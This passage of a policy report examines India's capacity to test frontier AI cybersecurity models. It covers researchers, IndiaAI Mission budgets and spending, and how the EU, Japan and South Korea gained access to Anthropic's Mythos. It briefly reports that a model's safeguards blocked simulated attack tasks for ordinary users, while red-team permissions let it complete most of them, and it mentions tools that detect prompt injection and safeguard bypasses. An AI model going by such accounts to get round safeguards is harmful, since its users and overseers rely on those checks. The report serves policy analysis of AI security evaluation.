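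Bal's comparison is weaker on this point because an old chip factory can sell chips for cars and appliances for decades, while an old AI model loses most of its value once a better one is free to download. The skills and materials used to build a model last longer, since engineers who have trained one model can train another, and a good set of security tasks with automatic checks can be reused with the next Indian model or a foreign open-weight one.

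CERT-In could find out whether the developers are learning fast enough by testing each new Indian model and the best open-weight model of the day on the same private set of Indian programs with known flaws. It would need to count false alarms as well as flaws found. If the gap between the Indian and open-weight models narrows from one version to the next, that would support the developers' argument. If it stays the same for several versions, the government would probably get more security by spending the money on tasks, checks and engineers, and letting the engineers use whichever open-weight model is best.

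## Researchers and research money

Building private test sets, automatic checks and trained models requires people and the salaries or grants to support them. India has millions of software workers but far fewer people who can design a test for a frontier model, and fewer still who have trained one. The government has also promised much more money for AI than it has spent.

### Security staff and model researchers

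The Press Information Bureau counts about 6 million people working in technology and AI in India. Foreign companies' global capability centres there employ 2.36 million people, according to *The Country That Trains the World's AI Engineers* (Kankar, 2026). Many of these workers could confirm the flaws that an AI model reports and write the patches. Indians are also one of the largest groups in bug-bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders for finding flaws.

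Designing an evaluation takes further skills. The evaluator has to build the test system, give the model good enough tools that a low score reflects the model rather than the setup, and estimate how much of the result could be luck. A good penetration tester, who breaks into systems with the owner's permission, can already build the test system and could probably learn the rest by working with someone experienced for some months.

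Training a frontier model is harder to learn. Few people outside a handful of companies have done it, and a mistake can waste weeks of time on thousands of chips.

The best count of researchers comes from Zeki, a company that identifies "top AI authors and inventors" from their papers, datasets and models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of AI statistics, uses Zeki's data. India has 50,460 of them, second to the United States among the countries in the data, which leave out China. But India has only about 3.6 per 100,000 people, compared with 65 in the United States.

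India's position also drops if only people with doctorates count. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Country | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Share with a PhD | People with a PhD |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | 42.0% | 92,600 |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | 51.1% | 17,600 |
| Germany | 48,520 | 25.8% | 12,500 |
| Canada | 31,450 | 36.6% | 11,500 |
| India | 50,460 | 18.5% | 9,300 |

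A PhD is the usual training in how to design an experiment, and universities need people with PhDs to supervise the next group of students. Security researchers can do good work without one, though, and many of the best never pursued one.

Only some of these researchers work on security. Saudi Arabia has the highest share specialising in security, privacy and cryptography, at 15%. India's share can be no higher, so it has at most about 7,600 such researchers. That figure includes people who work on encryption and have never tested an AI model.

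Umamaheshwar writes in *India's IT Empire Lags in Research To Shape the Future of AI* that India has fewer than 300 skilled AI researchers, but gives no source. That figure is far too low for AI researchers in general. It might be about right for people who could help train a frontier model, but there is no good count of them.

### The claim that India has 13.5% of the world's AI talent

This figure often appears in Indian commentary, usually attributed to Stanford. The Logical Indian's *Anthropic’s Rollback Exposed a Risk*, an article labelled as AI-generated, credits it to the 2025 AI Index.

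The Index's 2025 talent measures come from LinkedIn and cover how fast AI hiring is growing, how common AI skills are among members, and how many people with those skills move between countries. None of these measures a country's share of the world's talent. The Press Information Bureau (2025), which had reason to cite a flattering number, listed India's results on hiring, skills and the growth of its talent pool but didn't mention 13.5%.

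The 2026 edition doesn't support the figure either. India has 9.6% of the authors and inventors in the 21 countries that Stanford HAI lists, and adding China would reduce that share.

The mistake may come from a 2025 report by the investor Mary Meeker. According to NDTV's *Mary Meeker's AI Trends Report Highlights India, China*, India had 13.5% of ChatGPT's mobile app users, the largest share of any country. Someone may have confused users with talent, but this is only a guess.

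According to a white paper launched at the India AI Impact Summit in February, people of Indian origin make up almost 16% of the world's AI talent (IANS, *16 pc of world's AI talent is of Indian origin*, 2026). This figure is easy to misread because it includes engineers in California who may never work in India.

The Press Information Bureau also reported that India had "an annual hiring rate of about 33%". According to *India tops in AI hiring but trails in talent retention*, 33.4% was the year's growth in AI hiring relative to overall hiring, which can be fast even in a country with few AI jobs.

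LinkedIn's definition of AI talent is also broad. The Secretariat's *India Races Ahead In AI Talent, But Public Trust Is Slipping* says it includes any member who lists AI skills or has worked in AI. By that measure, AI skills are three times as common in Indian profiles as they are on average worldwide. This is good news for a bank hiring people to use AI tools, but it is little help in estimating how many people could evaluate Mythos.

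### Many papers, few of the most cited

Indian institutions contributed to 7.6% of the world's AI publications in 2024, or roughly 19,500 papers, according to Stanford HAI. *India's AI profile rises, but gaps remain, finds Stanford study* (D'Monte, 2025) reported a share of 9.2% for 2023. The fall may not be real, because the share of papers with no known country jumped to 39% in 2024. India's share of the remaining papers was about 12%.

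India does less well in the most influential research. It contributed to 4 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, compared with 46 for the United States and 41 for China. It also received about 530 of the 131,000 AI patents granted that year.

Open-source software shows a similar pattern. D'Monte reports that India had 19.9% of AI projects on GitHub, where programmers share code, in 2024. Only the United States had more. But Indian projects have about 3.6% of the stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow.

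These figures cover all of AI, so a few good papers on model security would hardly change them. They do suggest that India has many people who can contribute to projects but a shortage of people who lead projects that others build on.

### Who leaves, and for what pay

Most Indian students who reach the top of machine-learning research have gone abroad. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, from the American think tank MacroPolo, classified researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading conference, by where they took their first degree. In 2019 nearly all of those from India had left, but in 2022 about a fifth had stayed.

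More recent data show a smaller outflow than the headlines suggest. ThePrint's *India leads in AI talent, but also brain drain & anxiety* (2026) reports that India had a net outflow of 16.9 in 2025, the largest of any country in the Stanford data. That figure is a number of people, not a percentage, averaged over a rolling twelve months. It appears to be a monthly average, which would mean India lost about 200 researchers over the year, or 0.4% of its total. Singapore and Israel lost slightly larger shares.

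India's outflow used to be much larger. Stanford HAI's summary page, *Research and Development*, describes a sharply negative flow that rebounds near the end of the period. Over the same years, the United States' net gain fell from a peak of 325 in 2022 to 26 in 2025. ThePrint attributes India's improvement to the difficulty of getting into the United States rather than to better conditions at home. If that is right, the outflow could grow again as soon as American policy changes.

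LinkedIn's figures give a different impression because they cover a much wider group. They show a net loss in 2024 of 1.55 people with AI skills per 10,000 members, most of whom are probably software engineers rather than researchers. Neither measure accounts for the ability of the people who left, which matters because losing twenty experienced evaluators would hurt India more than losing a thousand people who only list AI skills on their profiles.

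Pay is an obvious reason for researchers to leave India. In 2023 the Indian government raised the standard stipend for a new doctoral student in science to Rs 37,000 a month, about $5,000 a year. In 2025 Anthropic advertised research engineer jobs at around $300,000 a year or more. A student's stipend isn't comparable to an experienced engineer's salary, and $300,000 buys less in San Francisco than in India, but an Indian laboratory still can't match that pay. It has a better chance of keeping people who want to stay near their families if it can give them interesting models to work on and a job that lasts longer than one grant.

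### Who does AI security research in India

India has research groups in this field. At the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru, Pal and colleagues showed in *ActiveThief* (2020) how an attacker can copy a hosted model by a method similar to the distillation that now worries American officials. They needed only 10–30% of the examples in a public dataset, though the models they copied were simple image and text classifiers.

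Alam and colleagues at IIT Kharagpur worked on the opposite problem. *Deep-Lock* (2020) describes a way to encrypt a model's parameters so that a stolen copy doesn't work without the key. An Indian developer with a model too dangerous to publish would have a use for such a method.

In *CrypTFlow* (2020), Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft's research laboratory in Bengaluru developed software that lets a model process a customer's data without the model's owner seeing the data. In principle, CERT-In could use such a method to have Mythos search a ministry's code without revealing the code to Anthropic. But Anthropic would have to agree to use it, and the method is far too slow. The system took about 30 seconds to classify one image with a model thousands of times smaller than today's largest.

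Government laboratories have concentrated on practical tools and guidance. C-DAC, the state computing organisation, built FakeCheck, which detects manipulated images and videos. The Defence Research and Development Organisation worked on a framework for evaluating the trustworthiness of military AI, which the armed forces launched in October 2024. The framework covers reliability, security, transparency, fairness and privacy. Infosys, an IT services company, released an open-source toolkit in 2025 that checks users' inputs to a model for prompt injection and attempts to bypass its safeguards.

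None of these six projects measures how well a frontier model can break into a network or find unknown flaws. The researchers behind them could learn to measure this, particularly the university groups, whose members already think like attackers. But one of the strongest laboratories belongs to an American company that sells access to frontier models, so the government can't simply ask it to become the national evaluator.

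### What the IndiaAI Mission promised

The Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of Rs 10,371.92 crore over five years. Financial Express lists how the government divided the money.

| Component | Outlay (Rs crore) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Foundation models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Startup financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| FutureSkills (training and fellowships) | 882.94 | 8.5% |
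| Application development | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Safe and Trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |

Safe and Trusted AI, the component of the IndiaAI Mission closest to testing and securing models, gets about 0.2% of the mission's budget. Spread over five years, that is about Rs 4.1 crore a year, roughly 0.5% of what Britain's AI Security Institute spends. The annual budget would cover the model fees for about three full tests of Mythos Preview on the institute's simulated company network, with little left to pay staff to run them.

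The component also has to pay for work unrelated to hacking. The mission chose its second batch of five projects from more than 400 proposals. Three deal with deepfakes and one with gender bias in models for farmers. The fifth, Anvil, is a tool from the company Globals ITeS and IIIT Dharwad for testing the security of language models. If the mission divided the Rs 20.46 crore equally among its 13 projects, each would get about Rs 1.6 crore.

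The low figure is easier to understand given that the Cabinet set it two years before Mythos, when few people in any government expected AI models to find thousands of unknown flaws. It would also be easy to raise. Employing thirty engineers at an assumed Rs 40 lakh a year each would cost Rs 60 crore over five years, which is three times the present allocation and about 0.6% of the mission's outlay.

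FutureSkills has far more money, which the government planned to use to support 500 doctoral students and thousands of undergraduates and master's students. Five hundred would be a useful addition to the 9,300 people with doctorates in the Zeki data. But a student who began in 2026 is unlikely to finish before 2030, so fellowships can't supply the evaluators CERT-In needs now.

### What it has spent

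An outlay is the spending limit for the whole programme. Each year parliament votes a budget, and the finance ministry revises it partway through the year if a ministry is spending more slowly than planned. Most of the figures below come from Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026). The first year's budget is converted from the $66 million given in Global Policy's *Becoming “Global AI garage” or “Digital colony?* (2025).

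| Financial year | Original budget (Rs crore) | Later figure (Rs crore) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | About 550 | 19.24 spent |
| 2025–26 | 2,000 | 800 revised estimate |
| 2026–27 | 1,000 | Not yet known |

Even if the mission spends the full amounts in the last two rows, it will have used about Rs 1,820 crore by March 2027. That is 18% of the outlay after three of the five years. To use the rest on time, it would have to spend nearly Rs 4,300 crore in each of the two remaining years, more than four times the current budget.

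Part of the shortfall comes from the way the government pays for computing. Agrawal (2024), in *Big chunk of India AI Mission fund to go into AI compute*, reported that the Rs 4,563 crore compute budget was for more than 10,000 GPUs. The mission has gathered over four times that number because it subsidises rentals instead of buying chips. According to the Centre for Society and Policy, it had committed about Rs 440 crore in subsidies by November 2025, which is less than a tenth of the budget. The low spending is partly due to the scheme's low cost and partly to idle chips.

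Announced grants can also take years to pay out. BharatGen's grant of September 2025 was larger than the revised budget for the whole mission that year, so either much of the money is due in later years or some of it comes from another source. A developer may therefore be unable to hire even after winning a grant.

### How money reaches a laboratory

A university group that wants to study model security can apply when the mission calls for proposals. A committee chooses the winners, and the ministry signs an agreement with the institution. Government grants normally arrive in instalments, and the university has to certify how it spent one before it gets the next. These checks protect public money but suit a slow-moving field better than a fast-moving one. If a group waits a year for approval to test a particular model, CERT-In may have no interest in that model by then.

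Researchers apply separately for computing time, and even a subsidised group has to pay most of the bill, so it needs money from another grant before it can use the chips. The full automatic allocation for a senior researcher costs as much as about 20 months of a new doctoral student's stipend.

The number of academics who get through this process is unclear. The Centre for Society and Policy counted 62 researchers and academic institutions and 42 government bodies on the computing portal in November 2025. In March 2026, TelecomTalk reported 27 approved projects from researchers or academia and 78 from government. The drop from 62 to 27 may reflect reclassification rather than a bottleneck, because the two groups add up to 104 in the first count and 105 in the second. Officials may have moved public universities into the government category. If so, academics use more of the pool than the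 March figures show.

Public money also comes through the National Mission on Interdisciplinary Cyber-Physical Systems, which funds research hubs at universities, including C3iHub, the cybersecurity hub at IIT Kanpur. Financial Express reports that the mission's total allocation, across all subjects, was Rs 815 crore in 2024–25 and Rs 750.6 crore the following year. A hub with several years of funding can employ engineers permanently, unlike a short project.

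The largest new source is the Research, Development and Innovation (RDI) fund, which pays companies through professional fund managers. In October the government committed Rs 7,131 crore to 19 new managers, who should raise an equal amount privately, according to EconoTimes' *India's Research Fund Commits ₹7,131 Crore to 19 New Managers* (2026). People Matters' *India commits $25 billion to build next generation AI* quotes the head of an investors' association, who expects about $25 billion in total, including $11 billion from the government. That total will be split among AI, chips, drones, space technology and advanced manufacturing.

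This money could help companies that hope to sell security tools, such as Soket or BreachX, but it is unlikely to pay for evaluators. A public test of whether Mythos misses flaws in Indian banking software would help every bank in the country, yet a fund manager has no obvious way to earn a return on it.

### Three plans for Rs 20,000 crore

Several plans involve a figure of Rs 20,000 crore. The RDI fund was allocated that amount for 2025–26. Outlook Business' *How India’s ₹20,000 Crore AI Mission Could Be a Game Changer* describes an earlier plan to nearly double the IndiaAI Mission's outlay to about the same amount. The mission's annual budgets have fallen since then.

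The third is a proposed National Frontier AI and Compute Fund, also of Rs 20,000 crore. By December there was no public sign that the government had adopted it. It would be almost twice the size of the IndiaAI Mission, so its supporters would have to explain why a second fund would spend faster than the first. It might well do so if it had its own staff and multi-year contracts, but probably not if it used the same committees and annual budgets.

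Departments could also spend more from their existing budgets. In 2020 the Data Security Council of India recommended that ministries set aside 15–20% of their technology spending for cybersecurity. A ministry with a technology budget of Rs 100 crore would then spend at least Rs 15 crore a year on it. Most of that would rightly go on replacing old systems and installing patches, but a twentieth of it, Rs 75 lakh, would pay for an engineer or two to try models on the ministry's own code.

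### Is money the main problem?

Global Policy argues that India's financial commitment lags far behind those of the United States and China. This is true for training frontier models. A training run the size of Grok 4's would cost about Rs 5,250 crore at the Indian pool's unsubsidised price, more than the mission's entire compute budget. Private investors are unlikely to fill the gap. Indian AI startups raised $1.3 billion last year, according to a Rhodium Group analysis cited by Financial Express, while ThePrint puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in 2025.

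India would need more than $5.5 million to match DeepSeek's result, which people often cite as evidence that money matters less. Global Policy reports that DeepSeek built its model for that sum with 200 employees, but DeepSeek's own technical report states that a figure of about this size covers only the chip time for the final training run. The figure excludes salaries, earlier research and failed experiments.

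Kapoor and Zutshi, of the Institute for Competitiveness in India, wrote in June that a frontier laboratory needs research depth and a willingness to fail, and that India's IT services industry built its success on cheap labour instead. A services company promises a client a working system by a certain date. It can't bill anyone for a year that an engineer spends on an idea that doesn't work, though such failures are a normal part of research. Umamaheshwar adds that Indian companies prefer paying dividends to funding research.

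India spends 0.6% of its GDP on research and development according to Palit and Kaur's *India's Foundational Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Model Ambitions* (2026), or 0.7% according to Umamaheshwar. The United States spends roughly 3.5% and China more than 2.5%. Companies pay for a little over a third of Indian research, compared with about three-quarters in those two countries.

The mission's unspent budget also suggests that money is not the main constraint. If Indian laboratories had many researchers who lacked only funds and chips, demand for both would probably be much higher. But this evidence is not conclusive, because slow committees and the need for researchers to pay most of the computing bill could also leave the budget unspent.

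The two explanations overlap more than their supporters admit. A country that has spent little on research for decades will have few people to supervise doctoral students, and companies will then find few researchers to hire. With a steady employer that paid for research, people at the Microsoft laboratory in Bengaluru did work good enough for any university to publish, which counters the idea that Indian talent lacks depth.

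Kapoor and Zutshi think India needs the conditions for "ten Sarvams". They point to Singapore, which recruited scientists from abroad, gave them well-funded institutes and built a biotechnology industry over decades. Singapore's long-term approach is worth copying, but ten companies may be the wrong aim for now. Even Sarvam's core language-model group is small, and dividing India's few experienced model builders among ten companies could leave each too small to train a large model. China has instead concentrated resources in Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, which Palit and Kaur describe as pooling state money, academic experts and companies.

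Steady jobs seem more urgently needed than a larger fund for testing and adapting models. The government could check this cheaply by advertising thirty evaluation posts on five-year contracts, at close to what the global capability centres pay. If good candidates applied, India would have a team for perhaps Rs 12 crore a year. If they didn't, the shortage of people would be real, and the mission would have reason to move money from chips to training and to recruiting Indians working abroad.

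## How the European Union, Japan and South Korea have responded

The European Union, Japan and South Korea are richer than India and have closer ties to the United States, but in April 2026 they had no model like Mythos either and had to ask Anthropic for access. Japan sought access through its alliance with the United States. The EU negotiated terms for months, although it also has a law that lets it demand access to models for testing. South Korea got access quickly, lost it within days, and then proposed to spend $3.5 billion on its own frontier model.

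### Access to Mythos

The American government helped Japan get access to Mythos. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on a visit in May that Japan's government and financial institutions would have the model within two weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Japan government to get access to Anthropic’s latest AI*. Anthropic granted access on 2 June, a few days later than Bessent had said. Japan Today's *Gov't, banks given access to latest Anthropic AI model for security* reports that major Japanese banks already had GPT-5.5-Cyber, a similar model from OpenAI.

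South Korea gained access at the same time. Its science ministry said on 3 June that the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), which does work similar to CERT-In's, had joined Project Glasswing, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model, Science Ministry says*. The Financial Times named Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix and SK Telecom among the companies included.

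The EU waited longer for access. Anthropic offered it to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in late May, but the two sides argued over its type and scope. One question was how much access Anthropic would get to European systems while ENISA used the model, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*. CERT-In is similarly worried about sending code to Anthropic. On 10 September the European Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, but Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) adds that the agency would not get the newer Mythos 5.1. ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

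Japan and South Korea waited eight weeks after the April announcement for a government account, while the EU waited about five months and India nearly seven months.

Between April and July, organisations already in Glasswing used AI to find at least 129,000 software flaws, more than 33,000 of them serious or critical (민, 2026, *AI 기업 ‘최강 모델’ 전문가에 개방… 사이버 공격 전에 취약점 찾아낸다*). Europeans and Indians benefit from the patches for any of this software that they also run, but their own government systems did not get the same check.

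Anthropic now vets organisations for different levels of access, so having an account does not guarantee full use of a model. The company gave its Opus 5.5 model 50 simulated attack tasks, and 민 reports that its safeguards stopped every one at the first step under the settings for ordinary users. With the permissions given to approved "red teams", who attack systems to test them, the same model completed 34. A national agency therefore needs to negotiate its permissions as carefully as which model it can use.

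### What the June order did to allies

South Korea's treaty alliance with the United States did not protect its access, and neither did the fact that its companies make much of the memory that AI chips need.

SK Telecom lost access to Mythos days before the export controls. According to a Tom's Hardware report reposted on SoylentNews, the White House ordered Anthropic to revoke the access over the company's alleged ties to China. SK Telecom had seven employees in China and earned about $1.9 million there in 2024. The concern was apparently its parent, SK Group, which has large interests in Chinese chips and energy. SK Telecom denied any ties to China.

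*Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (Nam, 2026) reports that the order of 12 June then cut off the other Korean organisations as well. It is unclear why, because the order covered Mythos 5 but not Mythos Preview, and only Preview existed when KISA joined on 3 June. Either the Korean organisations had moved to Mythos 5 during the three days it was available, or Anthropic cut off more than the order required.

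Five days after the order, Anthropic opened an office in Seoul and signed a memorandum of understanding with the science ministry, but this did not restore access. On 1 July, after the United States had lifted the controls, Korean officials and companies still knew only what was in Anthropic's public notice, according to 안 (2026), in *美정부, '앤트로픽 AI 수출통제' 해제…韓 글래스윙 협력 재개되나 [종합]*. Access had returned by October, though it is unclear how much the Korean companies use the newest models.

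South Korea responded by seeking a domestic substitute. On 16 July, Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon said that the country would have its own cybersecurity model by the end of the year, built by further training its existing models on security data. Park (2026), in *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model*, links the plan to the American clampdown. That week, India asked Sarvam and BharatGen for much the same thing.

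Japan moved closer to the American companies instead. In June its government published a draft revision of its national AI plan, six months after adopting the original. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reports that the draft promises more cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers. That month, the electronics company NEC, Anthropic and eight Japanese financial institutions began a joint project on AI in finance, described in Telecompaper's *NEC, Anthropic and eight financial institutions launch AI collaboration initiative*. Amari's *Banks in Japan Turn to AI for Cyberdefense* (2026) reports that by August, Japanese banks were working with both Google and Anthropic on cyberdefence.

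Japan's choice is cheaper and gives its banks better tools now, but the banks could lose access to them under another order like June's. The EU had no access at the time of the June order and kept negotiating.

### The power to test a model

The EU has by far the strongest law of the three. Its AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses one. That threshold is about half the compute that Epoch AI estimates was used to train GPT-4.

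The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties. It can ask a developer for documents. If they don't show whether the developer is complying, Article 92 of the Act lets the office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk. The developer must then give access through its programming interface or by other technical means, which can include source code. If it refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026.

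Article 92 covers only models on the European market, so it doesn't give the AI Office the access before release that Britain's institute gets by agreement. It also only allows the office to check models, so the office couldn't invoke it to have Mythos search a European tax portal for flaws.

Mythos 5.1 would be a test case for the AI Office's power to examine models. Anthropic withheld it from ENISA but sells Fable 5.1, which has the same weights, to the public. The AI Office could argue that the underlying model is therefore already on the market, and demand to examine it without the public version's safeguards. Anthropic might well contest this. If the US government issued another export order, the company would have to choose between an EU fine and breaking American law, and it would probably obey the order.

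There is no public sign that the Commission used its new power to get Mythos 5. Its spokesperson attributed its access to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. The threat of a fine may have helped, but Japan got the model three months earlier without any such threat.

The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many were lawyers and policy officials rather than people who could run a cyber test.

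Japan's AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 inside a government technology agency and had only a few dozen staff in its early years. It cannot compel developers, and Japan's 2025 AI law lets the government investigate harms and give advice but sets no fines. The institute relies on agreements instead, including one that Anthropic signed in October 2025 to cooperate on evaluation. That agreement did not give Japan early access to Anthropic's Mythos model. At the start of June 2026, according to Mediafax, the British government was still the only body outside the United States known to have had access.

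South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened within a state research institute in November 2024, with a planned staff of about 30. The country's AI law, in force since January 2026, imposes safety duties on developers of models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, and officials can demand documents when they suspect a violation. But a developer that refused could easily afford the largest fine, 30 million won (about $22,000), and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

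The European Union, Japan and South Korea each had a testing body by the end of 2024, while India had still not formally set up its own in October 2026. None of the three has published tests of Mythos comparable to the British institute's.

### Mistral and the European effort

Europe's best-known AI developer is Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023 and funded mainly by private investors. The largest investor in its 2025 funding round was ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, which put in €1.3 billion. The EU has concentrated its own plans on computing power. In February 2025 the Commission set a target of mobilising €200 billion for AI, including a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres. Most of the €200 billion was to come from private companies.

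On 6 October Mistral began offering its new model, Large 4, to cybersecurity specialists and government bodies. It planned to publish the weights on 27 October. 민 reports that these early users got a version with fewer restrictions than the public one, so they could test how well it could be used for attack and defence.

This order makes sense for an open-weight model, but defenders had only three weeks, and few organisations can find and patch many vulnerabilities in that time.

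Mistral has not published cybersecurity scores for Large 4 that can be compared with those of Mythos. Its earlier models were well behind. According to 이 in *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배*, the main European models scored below 31 in August on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines results from several difficult general tests. The leading American model scored 63.

Large 4 could still give CERT-In a second opinion on what Chinese open-weight models find, without relying on either Beijing or Washington.

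### South Korea's competition for a national model

In 2025 the South Korean government chose five teams to develop national foundation models, gave them chips and data, and began eliminating the weaker teams in rounds. The three teams left after August were LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the startup Upstage. The government planned to pick two finalists in February 2027.

In the judging, published tests counted for 40 points out of 100, ten experts awarded up to 35, and a panel of 49 professional users and 185 members of the public awarded up to 25. *‘국가대표 AI’ LG·SKT·업스테이지 3파전 압축… 모티프 ‘탈락’* (서울신문, 2026) reports that the first and last of the four teams were 4 points apart on the tests and 5 apart on the users' ratings. Users' ratings could therefore outweigh a lead on the tests. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif Technologies was eliminated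 in August despite strong results on global benchmarks. Its model had the highest score of any from outside the United States and China.

That would be a poor way to choose a model for finding software flaws, because most of the public can't judge how well a model does this, though it may be a reasonable way to choose an office assistant.

The Korean teams improved quickly. In January their best model scored 32 on the Artificial Analysis index, 19 points behind the leader. By August their best scored 47, 16 points behind. If the gap kept closing by three points every seven months, Korean models would catch up in about three years. But the August score was still below the 51 that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored in January. The index measures general ability rather than hacking, and Kimi K3 did much better on general ability than on hacking.

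The programme wasn't very expensive. Renting 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips for six months costs about 40 billion won (roughly Rs 270 crore) per team. The Indian government counts its whole support for Sarvam as Rs 246.72 crore, which is close to what each Korean team gets for half a year.

### The $3.5 billion project

The Korean government decided that even this was too slow. It told companies and experts that it could either keep dividing chips among competitors or concentrate the chips, and they agreed that a Korean model could get near the frontier only if the government concentrated them.

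Its 2027 budget proposal therefore includes 4.7 trillion won for a single frontier project, about three times the IndiaAI Mission's five-year outlay. Most of the money would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's newest Vera Rubin chips. Another 800 billion won would buy training data, about a trillion high-quality tokens according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. 조 (2026), in *국가대표 AI ‘투트랙’ 재편…프런티어 AI에 4.7조 출자 추진*, adds that 25 billion won would bring in 20 researchers from abroad. That is over $900,000 each, which suggests Seoul expects to compete with American salaries.

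According to The Korea Times' *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026), the state would invest in the project rather than give it a grant, so that the public could share any profit, and private investors would have to match the state's money. Parliament was due to vote on the budget in December. If it approved the budget, work would begin in March 2027, according to The Standard's *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model*.

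Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, is aiming for a model close to the best Chinese open ones, not a rival to Mythos. He thinks such a model would solve a great many problems. At a press briefing on 2 October, he called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with American companies, according to 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*.

Korea would spend around $7 billion, half of it private, to get close to the level of models that anyone can already download. Unlike downloading a model, the project would teach Korean engineers to build the next one, and no foreign developer could withhold the result. Whether this is worth the money depends mostly on how likely Seoul thinks Chinese companies are to stop publishing their models' weights.

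### The four compared

The index scores in the last row are from August, before Artificial Analysis revised the index. OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로* reports that only American, Chinese and Korean models then scored above 40, so Japanese and Indian models scored 40 or lower. The plan in Japan's spending row comes from Japanese press reports from December 2025.

| | European Union | Japan | South Korea | India |
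|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government access to Mythos | ENISA, September | Government, June | KISA, June, with an interruption | CERT-In, by early November |
| After the June order | Kept negotiating | Closer work with American developers | Planned a cyber model, then a frontier model | Used other models, asked two developers for a Mythos-like one |
| Public testing body | AI Office, over 125 staff in 2025 | AI Safety Institute, a few dozen | AI Safety Institute, about 30 planned | AI Safety Institute, not formally constituted by October |
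| Legal power over developers | Can demand access; fines up to 3% of turnover | Can investigate and advise; no fines | Can demand documents; fines up to 30 million won | No law on testing |
| Public money for domestic AI | €20 billion fund planned for data centres | About ¥1 trillion planned over five years | 4.7 trillion won proposed for 2027 | Rs 10,372 crore over five years, mostly unspent |
| Best domestic model on the index | Below 31 | 40 at most | 47 | 40 at most |

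### What India could change

Close relations with the US government seem to explain the speed of access better than law does. Japan, which had a promise from the US Treasury but no legal power, got access to Mythos three months before the EU. The comparison is imperfect because the EU also bargained harder over terms, while Japan may have accepted Anthropic's terms. An alliance with the US shortened the wait but gave no protection from the June order.

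India won't become a US treaty ally within a few years, but it could make its request the way Japan did. Japan treated Mythos as a matter of financial stability and got a senior American official to commit to a date. India's finance minister was talking to the country's banks about Mythos in April and could raise the next such model directly with the US Treasury. A public promise would also be harder for the US government to abandon than the oral assurance Krishnan reported in June.

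India could also include a clause like Article 92 in the AI bill it is preparing. Anthropic would have some reason to comply, since India is one of its largest markets. The clause would achieve little without a team to run the tests, but Japan and South Korea each planned or started such a team with only a few dozen people.

Lim Jong-in of Korea University told Nam that South Korea should use its strength in chip manufacturing to secure access to American models. Nvidia's AI chips need a kind of memory that only a few companies make, which gives South Korea some leverage. But SK Hynix, one of those companies, had invested in Anthropic, and the White House still ordered Anthropic to cut off SK Hynix's sister company, SK Telecom. South Korea would also lose its best customers if it refused to sell memory. India will not have a comparable industry for many years, but the Korean case suggests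 that this limits its leverage less than one might expect.

The gap in research will also take a long time to close. South Korea spends about 5% of its GDP on research and development and Japan about 3.4%, while India spends 0.6–0.7%. South Korean companies such as LG and SK Telecom had their own research laboratories before the government offered them chips. India can't create such laboratories quickly, though it could recruit twenty experienced people from abroad, as South Korea plans to do.

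India could copy the Korean tests even sooner, though not the users' vote. It could require every developer that receives IndiaAI Mission money to submit its model to the same outside tests, with the results published.

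## Should India build its own frontier security model?

Supporters of a national model usually appeal to sovereignty, which can mean making AI at home, keeping data in the country, or being able to keep operating if a foreign supplier stops service. Each goal would require different spending, so the case for a national model depends partly on which one India wants.

### What technological sovereignty means

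*Technology Sovereignty as an Emerging Frame for Innovation Policy* (Edler, Blind and colleagues, 2021) gives one of the most careful scholarly definitions of technology sovereignty. A state has it if it can provide the technologies it considers critical to its welfare, competitiveness and ability to act, and can develop them or get them from other economies "without one-sided structural dependency".

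For a security agency, this essentially means being able to keep working whatever outside suppliers decide. In *Why India Needs AI Sovereignty*, the columnist Srinivasan (2026) similarly wants India to be able to keep working when a price, a licence or an embargo changes.

Self-sufficiency is a different goal, which Edler and colleagues explicitly reject. A country can be self-sufficient without being sovereign in any useful sense. If India built every part of a security model at home but the model missed most serious flaws, India would still lack the function it needed the model for.

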